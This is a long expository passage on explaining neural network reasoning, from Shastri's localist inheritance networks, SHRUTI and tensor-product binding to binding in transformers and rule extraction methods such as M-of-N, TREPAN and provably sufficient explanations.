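The last row is an estimate because nobody has entered figures for people who are both Republican and Christian. Of the 60 pacifists, 24 are Christian, or 40%. If the same share holds among the 16 Republican pacifists, 6.4 of them are Christian. The same calculation for the 64 Republican non-pacifists gives 36/140 × 64, or about 16.5 Christians. Shastri derives this method from the principle of maximum entropy, which roughly means assuming nothing beyond the known figures. His simulation gave Rick 0.39 for pacifist and 1.00 for non-pacifist. It gave Dick 1.00 for pacifist and 0.66 for non-pacifist, a ratio of about three to two.

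Rick's case is harder to put into a sentence than Opus's. A program that lists the active facts might print, "Rick is probably not a pacifist, because he is a Mormon, Mormons are Christians, most Christians are not pacifists, and most Republicans are not pacifists." Every clause is true of the network, but a reader would wrongly conclude that Rick's religion counted against his being a pacifist. It counted in favour, because Christians in the network are pacifists more often than people in general are. A Republican with no recorded religion scores 0.25, and adding the Mormon link raises this to 0.39.

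The sentence therefore fails the standard of Mayne and colleagues, because it would lead someone to predict the wrong change if Rick left his church. A better one would be: "Rick is probably not a pacifist, mainly because he is a Republican; his religion makes pacifism somewhat more likely." A program has to compare each group with the population as a whole to produce this sentence. The network contains the figures needed for that comparison, but a list of the active units does not show it. Readable units make a faithful explanation possible here, but whether the user gets one depends on how the program selects and phrases the information it reads from them.

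### What an explanation component can and cannot report

Diederich's claim that every intermediate state is meaningful needs some qualification, because some units in Shastri's network stand for nothing in the domain. Relay units control the direction in which activation flows through the hierarchy, and the "inherit" unit marks the type of question. A log that included these units would contain the kind of bookkeeping that filled the Digitalis Advisor's trace.

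An activation level also doesn't show where the activation came from. The unit for "non-pacifist" could reach the same level because of a person's party, religion or both. An explanation component therefore has to follow the links as well as read the units, or keep a log during the inference as MYCIN did. Activation also spreads widely, so most of the active units will be irrelevant to the user's question. Feldman describes a network for recognising horses in which mentioning a horse partly activates all the units for its visual and other descriptions, and concludes that it makes no sense to speak of activating a single concept.

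Diederich's component answers only some "How" questions, which leaves out much of what users had wanted from expert systems. It has no counterpart to MYCIN's WHY, because Shastri's network never requests information partway through a query. A user might still want to know why the network rejected an answer. Shastri's method calculates support for each possible answer, which could be used to explain a rejection, but Diederich did not claim that his component could answer every such question.

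The lack of justifications is a more serious problem. The network can show that 70 of the 100 molluscs in its memory have shells, but it contains nothing about what a shell is for or why squid lack one. MYCIN's tetracycline rule had the same shortcoming. Translating knowledge into named units preserves any reasons the designer included, but it doesn't supply missing ones.

The networks also had a purpose other than explanation. Shastri (1989), in *The Relevance of Connectionism to AI*, offers them as a model of "reflexive" inference, which is fast and effortless. His example is a version of Little Red Riding Hood in which the wolf hears woodcutters nearby and decides to wait. Readers understand this at once and, on Shastri's account, are unaware of the chain of reasoning it takes: to eat the girl the wolf must approach her, she will scream, the woodcutters will hear and come to help, and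 they may hurt the wolf. An explanation component would show the user such steps by inspecting the network from outside, so even here a separate part of the system explains the network's conclusion.

Diederich justified his work by the needs of users, and held that experience with expert systems had shown explanations to be "absolutely crucial" for acceptance. His summaries of the 1989 and 1992 papers report no trial in which people used the explanations, so whether anyone found them helpful is an open question. The case for the explanation component therefore rests on its design. The component reads the same units that produce the answer, so its explanations are tied to the reasoning, as MYCIN's were.

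### Recruiting units for new concepts

A designer who assigns units to concepts by hand has to do so again for each new concept. Recruitment learning was an attempt to automate this. It starts with free units that have no role yet and only weak connections to the rest of the network. When a new concept comes up, the units for related concepts become active together. The network selects free units that happen to receive connections from all of them and strengthens those connections. The recruited units then stand for the new concept. Diederich worked on this in *Connectionist recruitment learning* (1988), before he turned to explanation.

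The method works only if suitable connections already exist. Feldman assumed that an adult brain grows essentially no new ones, and that it has about 100 billion neurons with about 10,000 connections each. If these connections were random, the expected number of neurons receiving input from both of two given neurons would be 10,000 × 10,000 / 100 billion, or 0.001. For a binding unit, which must connect to a concept, a property and a value, the expected number would be about one ten-billionth. Feldman therefore calls the chance of finding a single suitable unit essentially zero. But he reports that a compact cluster of about 20 units is quite likely to exist, and he treats this as an argument against coding each concept with one neuron.

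Unlike ordinary training, recruitment doesn't change what existing units mean, so a component could keep using their names. New units get a name when a teacher supplies one, for example by telling the network that a penguin is a bird that swims. But a group recruited only because certain concepts kept occurring together has no name, and it may stand for a class that people have no word for, like "dog or trout". Its links to named concepts would at least give the user a description.

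### The price of explicit structure

Shastri wrote a compiler that builds a network from a specification. Someone has to supply the concepts, the properties and their possible values, the hierarchy with the relative sizes of its classes, and counts such as how many Republicans are pacifists. His published tests involve a few religious and political groups and a branch of the animal kingdom. He expected a network for any realistic subject to need millions of units.

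The designer also has to arrange the knowledge so that inheritance is fast. Shastri shows that this is possible only if the concepts above the one in question that have information about the property form a tree. Whether they do can depend on an apparently minor choice. In his example, treating "pacifist" as a class like "Quaker" creates loops that make searching slow, while treating it as a value of the property "has belief" removes them.

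Localist networks need many more units when they have to represent combinations of features. Feldman considers a visual system that distinguishes ten values for each of six properties, such as size, colour and orientation. One unit for each combination requires a million units at every point in the image, and an image with a million points would need more units than the brain has neurons. He prefers units that respond to a precise value of one property and to broad ranges of the other five, because 1,920 of these are enough for each point. But these units bring back cross-talk. If two objects appear at the same place, the active units are equally consistent with two "ghosts", one with the size of the first object and the orientation of the second, and the other the reverse. An explanation based on these units could therefore cite an object that is not in the image.

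The compiler's specification contains no network-level detail, and it already includes every fact that an explanation of Opus or Rick would cite. An ordinary program could read those facts and apply the same arithmetic. The network adds speed, because its units work in parallel, and a possible account of how a brain might do the same reasoning. Diederich's argument therefore shows only that knowledge people have written down remains explainable when it runs as a network, which is weaker than showing that a network can explain what it has learned from examples.

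Some work of the period tried to narrow the gap between the two. Shastri noted that most of his weights are the proportion of times one unit was active when another was, which a network could in principle learn from experience. In *Spreading Activation over Distributed Microfeatures*, Hendler reported that passing activation over weights set by a distributed learning algorithm produced simple inferences of the structured kind. Diederich later turned to already trained networks and, with two colleagues, wrote *Survey and critique of techniques for extracting rules* (1995).

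Even within its own domain, a hand-built network is limited to the individuals its designer has included. Opus had a unit and a link to "penguin" before anyone asked how he moved. Before a user could ask about another penguin, someone would have to add a unit and a link for it.

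## Can an explicitly structured network handle new facts about new individuals?

Having to add a unit for every new penguin is a bigger problem for a program that reads stories, where almost every sentence brings a new fact about somebody. Charniak raised this problem in *Connectionism and Explanation* (1987). He built programs that work out why the characters in a story act as they do, so "explanation" in his title means explaining a character's behaviour. If the story says that Jack went to the supermarket, the program should infer that he is going to shop.

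Charniak wanted connectionism to work for this. His own program searched a conventional semantic network and kept finding the same motive twice, once as "shopping" and once as "supermarket shopping", and he had to rank the more specific one higher. He thought a network like one of David Rumelhart's would avoid the problem. Rumelhart had given each household object a unit and set the weight between two units by how often their objects occur in the same room. When he switched on "clock" and "sink", the units for other kitchen objects came on too. In a similar network for shops, "supermarket" would switch on the units for baskets, food and a bakery counter as a single pattern, with no duplicate motive to remove.

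But that network could infer only that supermarket shopping was going on. To infer that Jack was doing it, it would need a unit for "Jack supermarket-shopping", which nobody could have built before the story mentioned Jack. Charniak asked how a network would create such a unit and what the unit would connect to. The network would also need units for Jack getting a basket, Jack putting food in it and Jack taking the food to the checkout. A conventional program builds a new data structure for each of these inferences as needed.

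An explanation component would run into the same difficulty. If a user asks why the system expects Jack to be carrying a basket, the network must represent that Jack, rather than someone else in the story, went to the supermarket. The binding problem is the problem of representing which individual fills which role. Shastri and Ajjanagadde (1990), in *From simple associations to systematic reasoning*, treat it as a form of cross-talk. Activating all the concepts in "John gave Mary a book" and "Susan bought a car" could also produce the "ghost fact" that Susan gave John a car.

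The binding units of Shastri's earlier semantic networks prevent this for lasting facts such as the taste of ham. They don't help with facts that arise during a chain of quick inferences, because each step should take only tens of milliseconds and Shastri and Ajjanagadde assume that connections can't change that fast.

Charniak knew of one alternative: reserve one group of units for the relation and another for each of its arguments, so that different patterns in a group stand for different individuals. He complained that the whole network then represents a single proposition. It can fill in a missing part of that proposition but no longer fills in the surrounding situation, the ability that had attracted him. He compared it to a horse on two legs and wrote, "If I have to walk I would rather do it in Lisp". Lisp was the usual programming language of AI at the time.

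### Binding by timing

Shastri and Ajjanagadde's solution uses when each unit fires. They call their system SHRUTI in the journal article *From simple associations to systematic reasoning* (1993). Its active units fire in a repeating cycle of about 10 milliseconds, and each individual under discussion has its own time slot in the cycle. Each role also has a unit, which fires in the slot of the individual filling that role.

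Their main example uses two rules: if someone gives a recipient an object, the recipient owns it, and owners can sell what they own. Each rule is a set of links between roles, so "recipient" is linked to "owner" and "object given" to "object owned", and these are linked in turn to the roles of "can sell". A unit driven through one of these links fires in time with the unit driving it. Suppose the network receives the fact that John gave Mary a book.

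| Slot | Individual | Roles firing at the start | Added after one cycle | Added after two cycles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | John | giver | none | none |
| 2 | Mary | recipient | owner | potential seller |
| 3 | the book | object given | object owned | object that can be sold |

After about 20 milliseconds the network has inferred that Mary owns the book and can sell it. It represents "Mary owns the book" by "owner" firing with Mary and "object owned" firing with the book, not by a single unit for the whole fact. Inference time grows with the length of the chain but, as in Shastri's earlier networks, not with the amount of stored knowledge.

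An observer who records the firing can read each row as a list of the parts one individual plays, and can follow the links to see which rule added each part. This is enough to explain that Mary can sell the book because she owns it, and that she owns it because John gave it to her. An intervention would also support this explanation. If an experimenter forced "owner" to fire in John's slot instead of Mary's, "potential seller" would fire there too, and the network would represent John as able to sell the book.

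This answers most of Charniak's objection. Jack would still need a unit, as every individual does in this system, but all further conclusions about him would use existing role units. The system can infer that he gets a basket and goes to the checkout without adding units for those facts. Shastri and Ajjanagadde leave open how reading a sentence would set up the first bindings, and they offer no method for learning the rules. Someone has to write down what shoppers do, whereas Rumelhart's network learned about kitchens from examples.

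### When active roles are only questions

The system in the table reasons forwards from a new fact. Shastri and Ajjanagadde developed a more detailed version that reasons backwards from a question, and its firing pattern is easier to misread.

Suppose the network's long-term memory holds the fact that John gave Mary the book, and a user asks whether Mary can sell it. Activation passes backwards along the rules from selling to owning, and then to being given something and buying it, the two ways of coming to own it. "Recipient" and "buyer" both fire in Mary's slot. An explanation component that listed Mary's roles would report that she had bought the book, although "buyer" is active only because the network is checking that possibility.

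The designers gave each relation two more units to keep questions and answers apart. An "enabler" is active when the network is being queried about the relation, and a "collector" is active when the network asserts something about it. The stored fact about John matches the query and switches on the collector for giving, which switches on the collector for owning and then the one for selling. The collector for buying stays off. A faithful explanation therefore has to follow the active collectors. It also has to retrieve the giver's name from the wiring of the stored fact, which is the only place it appears because "John" never fires during this query.

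Negative answers are harder to explain. The network answers no if the collector for the relation in the question has stayed off for long enough, which shows only that the network found no proof. Sometimes a proof exists but exceeds the network's capacity, and then the explanation "No, because nothing I know implies it" would be false.

### How much the timing can hold

A slot lasts about 1 millisecond, so a 10-millisecond cycle has room for ten individuals. Shastri and Ajjanagadde consider seven more realistic, because real units would drift. They count this limit in the model's favour, since people also lose track of stories with more than about seven individuals.

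Drift also limits the length of a chain. With seven individuals, the gap between neighbouring slots is 0.4 of a slot's width, so each signal can drift by 0.2 before neighbours start to overlap. If every link shifts the timing by up to 0.05, the network can safely apply four rules in a row. With five individuals, the gaps are wider and it can apply ten. These are worst-case figures, and most chains could be longer. Beyond the limit, a role may fire partly in the wrong individual's slot, and an explanation read from the pattern would attribute the role to the wrong individual.

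The basic system can also hold only one temporary fact for each relation. It can't represent that John loves Mary and that Mary loves Tom at the same time, though a rule about jealousy would need both facts. Shastri and Ajjanagadde propose keeping about three copies of each relation's units. They suggest that people have a similar limit, and ask readers who doubt it to read once that Susan loves Tom, John loves Lisa, Tom loves Mary and Clara loves Tom, and then say who loves whom.

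Shastri (1992), in *Neurally Motivated Constraints on the Working Memory Capacity of a Production System*, estimates that working memory can hold at most about ten individuals and three facts per relation. His more cautious figures, based on recordings from the visual cortex of cats, are a cycle of at most 28 milliseconds and a slot of 6 milliseconds, which leave room for fewer than five individuals. The number of facts can still be very large, because many facts can involve the same few individuals.

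Love objects that synchrony has no direction, so it does not distinguish a role from its filler, and considers it unsuitable for complex nested bindings. This does little harm in the book example, because the designer has labelled "owner" as a role and "Mary" as a person. The labels help less with a sentence like "Ann knows that John gave Mary the book", where a whole fact fills a role in another fact.

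### Binding by multiplication

Smolensky (1990), in *Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures*, solved the binding problem without giving each role a unit of its own. Roles and fillers can both be distributed patterns, written as lists of numbers, or vectors. To bind a filler to a role, the network multiplies every number in the filler's vector by every number in the role's. The resulting grid of products is called an outer product, or tensor product, and each cell is the activation of one binding unit. A fact is the sum of these grids:

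fact = (filler 1 ⊗ role 1) + (filler 2 ⊗ role 2) + …

As an invented example, suppose John is (1, 2), Mary is (3, 1), the giver role is (2, 1) and the recipient role is (1, 1). Four binding units then represent "John gave to Mary".

| Binding unit | John as giver | Mary as recipient | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1, column 1 | 1 × 2 = 2 | 3 × 1 = 3 | 5 |
| Row 1, column 2 | 1 × 1 = 1 | 3 × 1 = 3 | 4 |
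| Row 2, column 1 | 2 × 2 = 4 | 1 × 1 = 1 | 5 |
| Row 2, column 2 | 2 × 1 = 2 | 1 × 1 = 1 | 3 |

The network holds only the last column. Both people contributed to its first unit's activation of 5, so that unit alone doesn't show who gave or received. "Mary gave to John" produces 7, 4, 4 and 3, so the code distinguishes the two facts.

Someone who knows the role vectors can recover the fillers. For each role, she calculates an unbinding vector, which gives 1 when multiplied by that role's vector and 0 when multiplied by the other's. (To multiply two vectors, she multiplies the matching numbers and adds the results.) The giver's unbinding vector is (1, −1), because 2 − 1 = 1 and 1 − 1 = 0. Multiplying it by each row of the grid gives 5 − 4 = 1 and 5 − 3 = 2, so the giver is (1, 2), the vector for John. The recipient's unbinding vector is (−1, 2). It gives −5 + 8 = 3 and −5 + 6 = 1, so the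 recipient is (3, 1), the vector for Mary.

Smolensky proves that this recovery is exact whenever the role vectors are linearly independent, so that none is a weighted sum of the others. A cruder method uses the role's own vector as the key and works only if the role vectors are at right angles to each other. The example's role vectors are not, so the key (2, 1) returns (14, 13), which is five parts John and three parts Mary. A reader with a slightly wrong key would also get a blend of the people involved.

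Adding several facts together can bring back ghost facts. The sum for "John gave to Mary" and "Susan gave to Tom" is identical to the sum for "John gave to Tom" and "Susan gave to Mary", because both contain the same two givers and two recipients, so no key can separate them. Smolensky describes the same confusion with pairs of letters. One remedy is to use more specific roles, such as "giver to Mary" instead of "giver".

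### Which one gives better explanations?

Tensor products weaken Diederich's contrast between explicit statements and knowledge spread over many units. Every binding unit helps represent both John and Mary, yet simple arithmetic can recover the statement. Recovering it requires a key, but the same key works for any new individual in the giver role, provided that the individual has a vector. A bound pair can also serve as a filler in a larger structure, so the method covers sentences like the one about Ann. The drawback is size, since 100 filler units and 20 role units require 2,000 binding units, and each level of nesting multiplies the number again.

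However, a tensor product represents a fact without specifying how the network gets from one fact to the next. A designer could write the rule about giving as a fixed set of weights that unbinds the recipient and binds the result to "owner". Its steps would then be as easy to inspect as SHRUTI's links. Smolensky didn't want networks to work that way because he thought that using connectionist systems merely to run symbolic rules would make them as brittle as the older programs. He preferred networks in which many units jointly determine the answer under many weak constraints. In such a network, a reader could recover "John gave Mary the book" before a step and "Mary owns the book" after it without finding a rule that connects them.

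SHRUTI is therefore the better basis for explaining a conclusion that involves few individuals and a short chain, because both its rules and its facts are visible. Tensor products are more relevant to trained networks, whose units have no labels. Some connectionists thought it pointless to design such codes, since a network with a good learning method would find its own. Smolensky replied that researchers would still have to explain how the learned code worked, and that observing networks had not been enough to do this even in much simpler cases.

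### Binding in trained language models

Researchers have since looked for bindings in transformers, the kind of network behind current language models. In a typical test, they give the model a short text describing which box holds the coffee and which holds the map, then ask about one of the boxes. The model has never seen this arrangement before, so it has to bind each object to its box while processing the text.

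Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, proposed that a language model attaches the same abstract tag, a "binding ID", to an entity and its attribute, and answers by finding the attribute whose tag matches the entity's. When they swapped the positions of two attributes' internal activations, the model still paired each attribute with its original entity, so it wasn't looking attributes up by their position in the context. These tags resemble SHRUTI's use of timing, which Barnden (1993), in *Time phases, pointers, rules and embedding*, had described as one case of a general method of binding two things by marking them in roughly the same way.

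*Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models* (2024) described the tag more specifically. It found that a subspace of the activations mainly encodes the order in which entities and attributes appeared in the text. Changing the activations within this subspace affected which attribute the model bound to which entity. A researcher who knew the subspace could use it somewhat as Smolensky's reader uses a role vector.

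Later work showed that order alone is not enough. *Mixing Mechanisms* (2025) studied nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters on ten binding tasks. It found that order works well for entities near the beginning or end of the text but becomes unreliable in the middle, where the models depend more on two other mechanisms. The lexical mechanism finds the answer through the word it was paired with, and the reflexive mechanism points directly to the answer.

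So a trained transformer can bind new individuals to new facts without built-in roles, and researchers can partly recover how. But an explanation such as "the model answered 'coffee' because coffee came third, and so did Box Z" might be faithful for a short list and wrong when the same question is about an item in the middle of a long one. SHRUTI uses one binding method for all facts by design, so anyone interpreting it doesn't have to find out which mechanism produced a given answer.

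## Can a trained network be turned into rules?

SHRUTI can't reason until somebody writes its rules. In the 1980s Stephen Gallant, a computer scientist at Northeastern University, built connectionist expert systems that instead learned their weights from examples. A program called MACIE (Matrix Controlled Inference Engine) stored the network as a table of whole numbers and composed a rule when a conclusion needed justifying. In *Automated Generation of Connectionist Expert Systems For Problems Involving Noise and Redundancy*, Gallant (1987) found it "amusing" that MACIE justified its conclusions with if-then rules when its knowledge base contained none.

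The paper's test case is an invented factory that makes lemonade from hydrogen, oxygen and lemons. The task is to diagnose which of eight faults has occurred, if any, from eight gauges that are each wrong between 5% and 25% of the time. The trained network scored about 810 out of 1,000 on noisy cases, while always giving the most common answer would have scored 513. It could diagnose a hydrogen fault even when both hydrogen gauges read normal, if the other readings fitted that fault. Gallant doubted that anyone could write a comparable set of rules by hand.

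MACIE could also reach a conclusion before it knew every input. Hatzilygeroudis and Prentzas, in *An Efficient Hybrid Rule Based Inference Engine with Explanation Capability*, give formulas for this kind of test in a later engine of their own. An input counts as 1 if true and −1 if false, and the bias is a constant that the unit adds to its sum:

known sum = bias + the total of weight × value over the known inputs

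remaining sum = the total of the weights over the unknown inputs, ignoring minus signs

If the known sum is further from zero than the remaining sum, the unknown inputs can't change the answer. The newer engine applies this test to Gallant's example about imaginary diseases. The unit for the drug Biramibio has a bias of −4, a weight of −3.6 for hair loss, and weights of 3.6 and 2.8 for two diseases. For a patient with hair loss, the known sum is −7.6 and the diseases can add at most 6.4. The engine therefore rejects the drug without a diagnosis and produces the rule "if the patient has hair loss, the treatment is not Biramibio". For 56 test patients with six symptoms each, MACIE needed 231 of the 336 possible answers, and the newer engine needed 202.

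The newer engine composes a rule from the inputs that favoured the conclusion, dropping those with the smallest weights if the others are enough to reach it. The same procedure works on network 1 from the discussion of faithfulness, which has weights of 2, 2 and 1 for a, b and c and answers yes if the weighted sum exceeds 2.5. When all three inputs are 1, the engine can drop c, because a and b already give 4, which exceeds 2.5. The explanation is "if a and b, then yes".

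This rule is correct for every input, but so are "if a and c, then yes" and "if b and c, then yes", which also apply to the same case, and nothing in the network is a reason to prefer the first. A reader could also wrongly take the first rule to mean that a was needed. If a changes to 0, the sum is still 3 and the answer is still yes. A rule of this kind lists inputs that were enough to produce the answer, though perhaps none of them was necessary.

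### Searching the weights

Fully describing network 1 takes all three rules. *Extracting Refined Rules from Knowledge-Based Neural Networks* (Towell and Shavlik, 1993) reviews Subset, a family of methods that finds such rules for each unit in turn. These methods assume that every unit is either almost fully on or almost fully off, so it behaves like a logical condition. They then try single incoming links, pairs, triples and so on, and write a rule for each combination that is sure to switch the unit on. In network 1, no single input is enough, but any pair is, which gives the three rules.

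The number of combinations doubles with each extra link. A unit with 20 incoming links has more than a million, so programmers have to limit the search. The results are also hard to read. If a unit needs any three of the conditions B, C, D and not-E, Subset returns four separate rules, and the reader has to spot the pattern. Towell and Shavlik designed a method called M-of-N to look for such patterns directly:

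1. Group a unit's incoming links by similar weight, and give every link in a group the group's average weight.
2. Remove any group that makes no difference to whether the unit switches on.
3. Keep the weights fixed and retrain the thresholds, because the earlier steps may have changed when units switch on.
4. Write each unit as a rule, in the form "at least M of these N conditions" where possible.

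One of their examples is a unit with four links of weight 1.1 and three of weight 6.1. If the threshold is 11, for example, one strong link and all four weak ones add up to only 10.5, while two strong links add up to 12.2. The weak links therefore never affect whether the unit reaches its threshold, and the rule is "at least two of the three strong inputs are on".

For network 1, the method first produces a weighted rule in which a and b each add 2 points if true, c adds 1, and the answer is yes if the total exceeds 2.5. For network 2, which has equal weights and gives the same answers, it produces "at least two of a, b and c". These rules distinguish the networks. But the method's last step can simplify the first rule to "a and b, or c with either of them", which is logically the same as the second. The simplified rule is easier to read but no longer shows that a counted twice as much as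 c.

Towell and Shavlik tested both methods on networks that already had some explicit structure. Their program KBANN translated biologists' rules into a network, with a unit for each concept in the rules, and added weak links so that training could correct mistakes. One task was to recognise promoters, short stretches of DNA that start the expression of a gene. The original rules rejected all 106 examples, including the 53 real promoters.

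| Task and method | Agreement with the network | Agreement where the network was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Promoters, Subset | 87% | 24% |
| Promoters, M-of-N | 99% | 10% |
| Splice junctions, Subset | 86% | 38% |
| Splice junctions, M-of-N | 93% | 31% |

Subset needed 322 rules for promoters and 364 for splice junctions, which are the boundaries of the DNA that a cell cuts out when it makes a protein. M-of-N produced fewer rules than the biologists had started with, and Towell and Shavlik considered them "somewhat murky" but far clearer than the network's 3,000 links. The networks made few mistakes on the training examples, but when they did make one, the rules usually gave a different answer (last column of the table). The rules therefore could not explain the cases a user is most likely to want explained.

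The readable names in the extracted rules came from the biologists. Towell and Shavlik assumed that training would not significantly change what the named units stood for. They found this usually true in the networks they examined, but cited earlier work suggesting that it may not hold in general. This supports Diederich's view that structure makes explanation easier, and extends it to a network that has learned something its designers didn't know. Without the initial rules, M-of-N could still describe each hidden unit, but somebody would have to work out what each unit stood for.

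### Proving a rule

Reading each unit as a separate condition works poorly with distributed representations. In *Extracting Rules from Artificial Neural Networks with Distributed Representations*, Thrun instead analysed the network as a whole. His method, validity interval analysis, gives each unit a range in which its activation must lie and proves a rule by showing that its opposite is impossible.

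To prove "if a and b, then yes" for network 1, the program sets a and b to 1, lets c lie anywhere from 0 to 1, and assumes the answer is no. A "no" requires a sum of at most 2.5, but these inputs give at least 4. No activations meet both conditions, so the rule is true. For the false rule "if a, then yes", the program finds no contradiction. With a set to 1, a "no" requires 2b + c to be at most 0.5, which narrows b to the range 0 to 0.25 and c to the range 0 to 0.5. Neither range is empty, so the rule stays unproven.

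In a network with several layers, the program passes such limits forwards and backwards between layers using linear programming, which finds the largest or smallest value that a set of linear constraints allows. Because the program handles each layer of weights separately, its ranges can be wider than the network's real ones, so it may fail to prove a true rule, but it never proves a false one.

Thrun used this method on a network that had learned, from 8,192 examples, how the joint angles of a robot arm determine the position of its tip. Some positions are unsafe because the arm would hit the table. The program started from a random arm position, for which the network's answer was known, and widened the range of each angle as long as it could still prove that the network's answer stayed the same. From one position it obtained the rule that the arm is safe if the second joint's angle is at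 most 90.5° and the third's is at most 27.3°. The rule used only two of the ten possible limits on the five joints and covered 17.1% of all configurations.

Later rules were less general. The first ten rules covered 30.2% of the configurations on average, the first 1,000 covered 61.6%, and the first 10,000 covered 84.4%. The boundary between safe and unsafe is curved and each rule describes a box, so filling the remaining gaps takes ever smaller boxes. Thrun wrote that "neural networks are their own best description" and doubted that any technique would ever turn arbitrary networks into compact and accurate rules.

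Even so, covering 84.4% of cases with proven rules is better than agreeing with the network 84.4% of the time. Rudin objected to a 90% faithful explanation because a user can't tell which cases belong to the other 10%. With proven rules, the user can identify the uncovered cases because no rule applies to them. However, the proof covers only the network's behavior, so if the network is wrong about where the table is, a proven rule may classify a position as safe when the arm would hit the table there.

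### Growing a tree from the network's answers

*Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, by Craven and Shavlik, describes TREPAN, a method that builds a decision tree from a trained network's answers without examining its weights. A decision tree is a branching series of questions about the input that ends in an answer.

The program first labels the training examples with the network's outputs, including the wrong ones. It then repeatedly extends the branch with the most room for improvement, measured as the share of cases that reach the branch times the share of those on which the tree and the network disagree. Ordinary tree-learning programs have few examples left when they choose questions deep in a tree. TREPAN generates new inputs that would reach the same branch and runs the network on them, so that it has at least 1,000 cases for choosing each question. A question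 may take the M-of-N form. The program stops when the network almost certainly gives the same answer for all cases within each branch, or when the tree reaches a size limit, which was 15 questions in the experiments.

Craven and Shavlik compared TREPAN with C4.5, a standard program that learns trees directly from the data. All percentages in the table are for test cases not used to train the networks.

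| Task | Network's accuracy | C4.5's accuracy | TREPAN's accuracy | TREPAN's fidelity | Questions in tree, C4.5 | Questions in tree, TREPAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 84.5% | 71.0% | 81.8% | 94.1% | 17.5 | 11.8 |
| Promoters | 90.6% | 84.4% | 87.6% | 85.7% | 11.2 | 9.2 |
| Protein-coding DNA | 94.1% | 90.3% | 91.4% | 92.4% | 155.0 | 10.0 |
| Votes in Congress | 92.2% | 89.2% | 90.8% | 95.9% | 20.1 | 11.2 |

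TREPAN's trees were more accurate than C4.5's on all four tasks, though the difference on promoters could have been due to chance. They were also smaller, especially for protein-coding DNA, where TREPAN's questions were more complicated but contained only 36 conditions in total, compared with 155 for C4.5. So the trained network helped the researchers find a short and fairly accurate description of the data that C4.5 had missed.

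The trees were less successful as explanations of the network. On promoters, the tree and the network disagreed in 14.3% of cases. There are only two possible answers, so either the tree or the network was right each time they disagreed. Given their accuracies, the network alone must have been right in about 8.7% of all cases, and the tree alone in about 5.7%. The network was wrong in 9.4% of cases, so the tree reproduced only about 40% of its mistakes.

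Even a tree with perfect fidelity might not use the same inputs as the network, as Rudin warned about COMPAS. *CGXplain* (2023) raises the same concern about later extraction methods, and adds that most of them optimise accuracy alone, which can produce thousands of rules.

### Faithful to the network or correct about the world?

Three years after his article on explanation, Diederich and his co-authors warned in a 1995 survey that trained networks might never realise their full potential without some ability to explain. Andrews and colleagues divided the methods into three classes, which Zhou (2004) summarises in *Rule Extraction*. Decompositional methods, such as Subset, extract rules for individual units and then combine them. Pedagogical methods, such as TREPAN, treat the network as opaque and look for rules that link inputs directly to outputs. Eclectic methods combine elements of both.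 Zhou counts Thrun's method as pedagogical, but that label fits the method's rules better than its procedure, which uses every weight.

The survey also proposed four criteria for judging extracted rules:

- **Fidelity:** how often the rules give the same answer as the network.
- **Accuracy:** how often they give the correct answer on new cases.
- **Consistency:** whether rules extracted after different training runs classify new cases in the same way.
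- **Comprehensibility:** how many rules there are, and how many conditions each one has.

None of the four examines whether the steps in the rules occur in the network. But a rule for a named unit, like those extracted from KBANN's networks, is a claim about an internal step, so an experimenter could test it by switching that unit on or off.

Zhou showed that accuracy and fidelity can conflict. If the network gets a new case wrong, the rules can copy the mistake and lose accuracy, or correct it and lose fidelity. Perfectly faithful rules are exactly as accurate as the network, but several researchers had reported it as a success when their rules were more accurate than the original networks. Towell and Shavlik's M-of-N rules for splice junctions are an example.

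Zhou's solution was to separate two purposes. Someone who wants an accurate and understandable classifier can use the network to find one and ignore fidelity, while someone who wants to understand the network should ignore accuracy. For this second purpose, Zhou considers rules that outperform the network undesirable, because they can't show how it works. For example, if a network wrongly rejects a loan applicant, rules that corrected the mistake would approve her, so they couldn't explain why she was rejected.

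Most work on rule extraction mixed two purposes, finding good rules for the task and explaining the network, and much of it served the first better. TREPAN's ten-question tree for DNA is a useful classifier whether or not it matches the network. Rudin's advice to use the simple rules in place of the network fits such cases well.

### Inputs that provably suffice

Finding a good set of rules can take an impractical amount of computing. Zhou, citing a 1996 paper by Mostefa Golea, reports that extracting rules from a trained network is NP-hard in many cases, which means no known method solves every instance in a time that stays manageable as the problem grows. Extracting rules directly from data is also NP-hard in many cases, so the difficulty doesn't come only from the way networks store knowledge.

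Some researchers still look for rules that describe a whole network. *Decoding Interpretable Logic Rules from Neural Networks* (2025) argues that such global rules explain more than rules about single cases. Others have returned to something close to MACIE's aim of finding, for one case, a set of inputs that is enough to settle the answer. In *Explaining, Fast and Slow*, Bassan, Elboher and colleagues (2025) define a sufficient explanation as a set of inputs that, when held fixed, guarantees the same classification however the other inputs change within a chosen distance, ε. The explanation is minimal if removing any one input from the set would break the guarantee.

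A simple program starts with all the inputs and tries to remove each in turn. For network 1, with all inputs at 1 and removed inputs free to take any value from 0 to 1, it can remove a, because b and c give 3, but it must then keep both b and c. If it tries to remove c first, it ends with a and b. The order of the search therefore determines which explanation the user sees. Two minimal explanations can also differ in size. *FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which one input is enough alone and two others are enough together, so both sets are minimal but only the first is the smallest possible.

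Checking whether a set is sufficient is easy for network 1, which has a single unit. With hidden layers, the check is NP-complete, and the program needs one check for every input. For a 32-by-32-pixel image, that is 1,024 checks if each pixel counts as one input.

Bassan and colleagues reduce the computation by running the checks on a smaller network. They merge units that behave alike and replace the exact outputs with ranges wide enough to include the original network's outputs. If a set of inputs is sufficient for the small network, it is provably sufficient for the original. A set that fails the check may still be sufficient for the original, because the ranges may be too wide. The program then makes the small network slightly larger and tries to shrink the explanation further.

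Bassan and colleagues illustrate the ranges with a small network that gives the input (0, 1, 1) 15 points for class 1 and 46 for class 2. If the second and third inputs stay at 1 and the first varies from 0 to 1, class 1 gets between 15 and 22 points and class 2 between 46 and 55. The ranges don't overlap, so the last two inputs are sufficient to determine the class. They also tested faster methods that offer no proof and found that most of the resulting explanations were not sufficient.

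Boumazouza and colleagues avoid exact checks for most of the search because exact solvers don't scale to large networks. The order in which these solvers try the inputs also strongly affects the running time and the size of the explanation. Choosing a good order requires knowing which inputs matter, which is what the explanation is supposed to show. Their method, FAME, instead removes many inputs at once.

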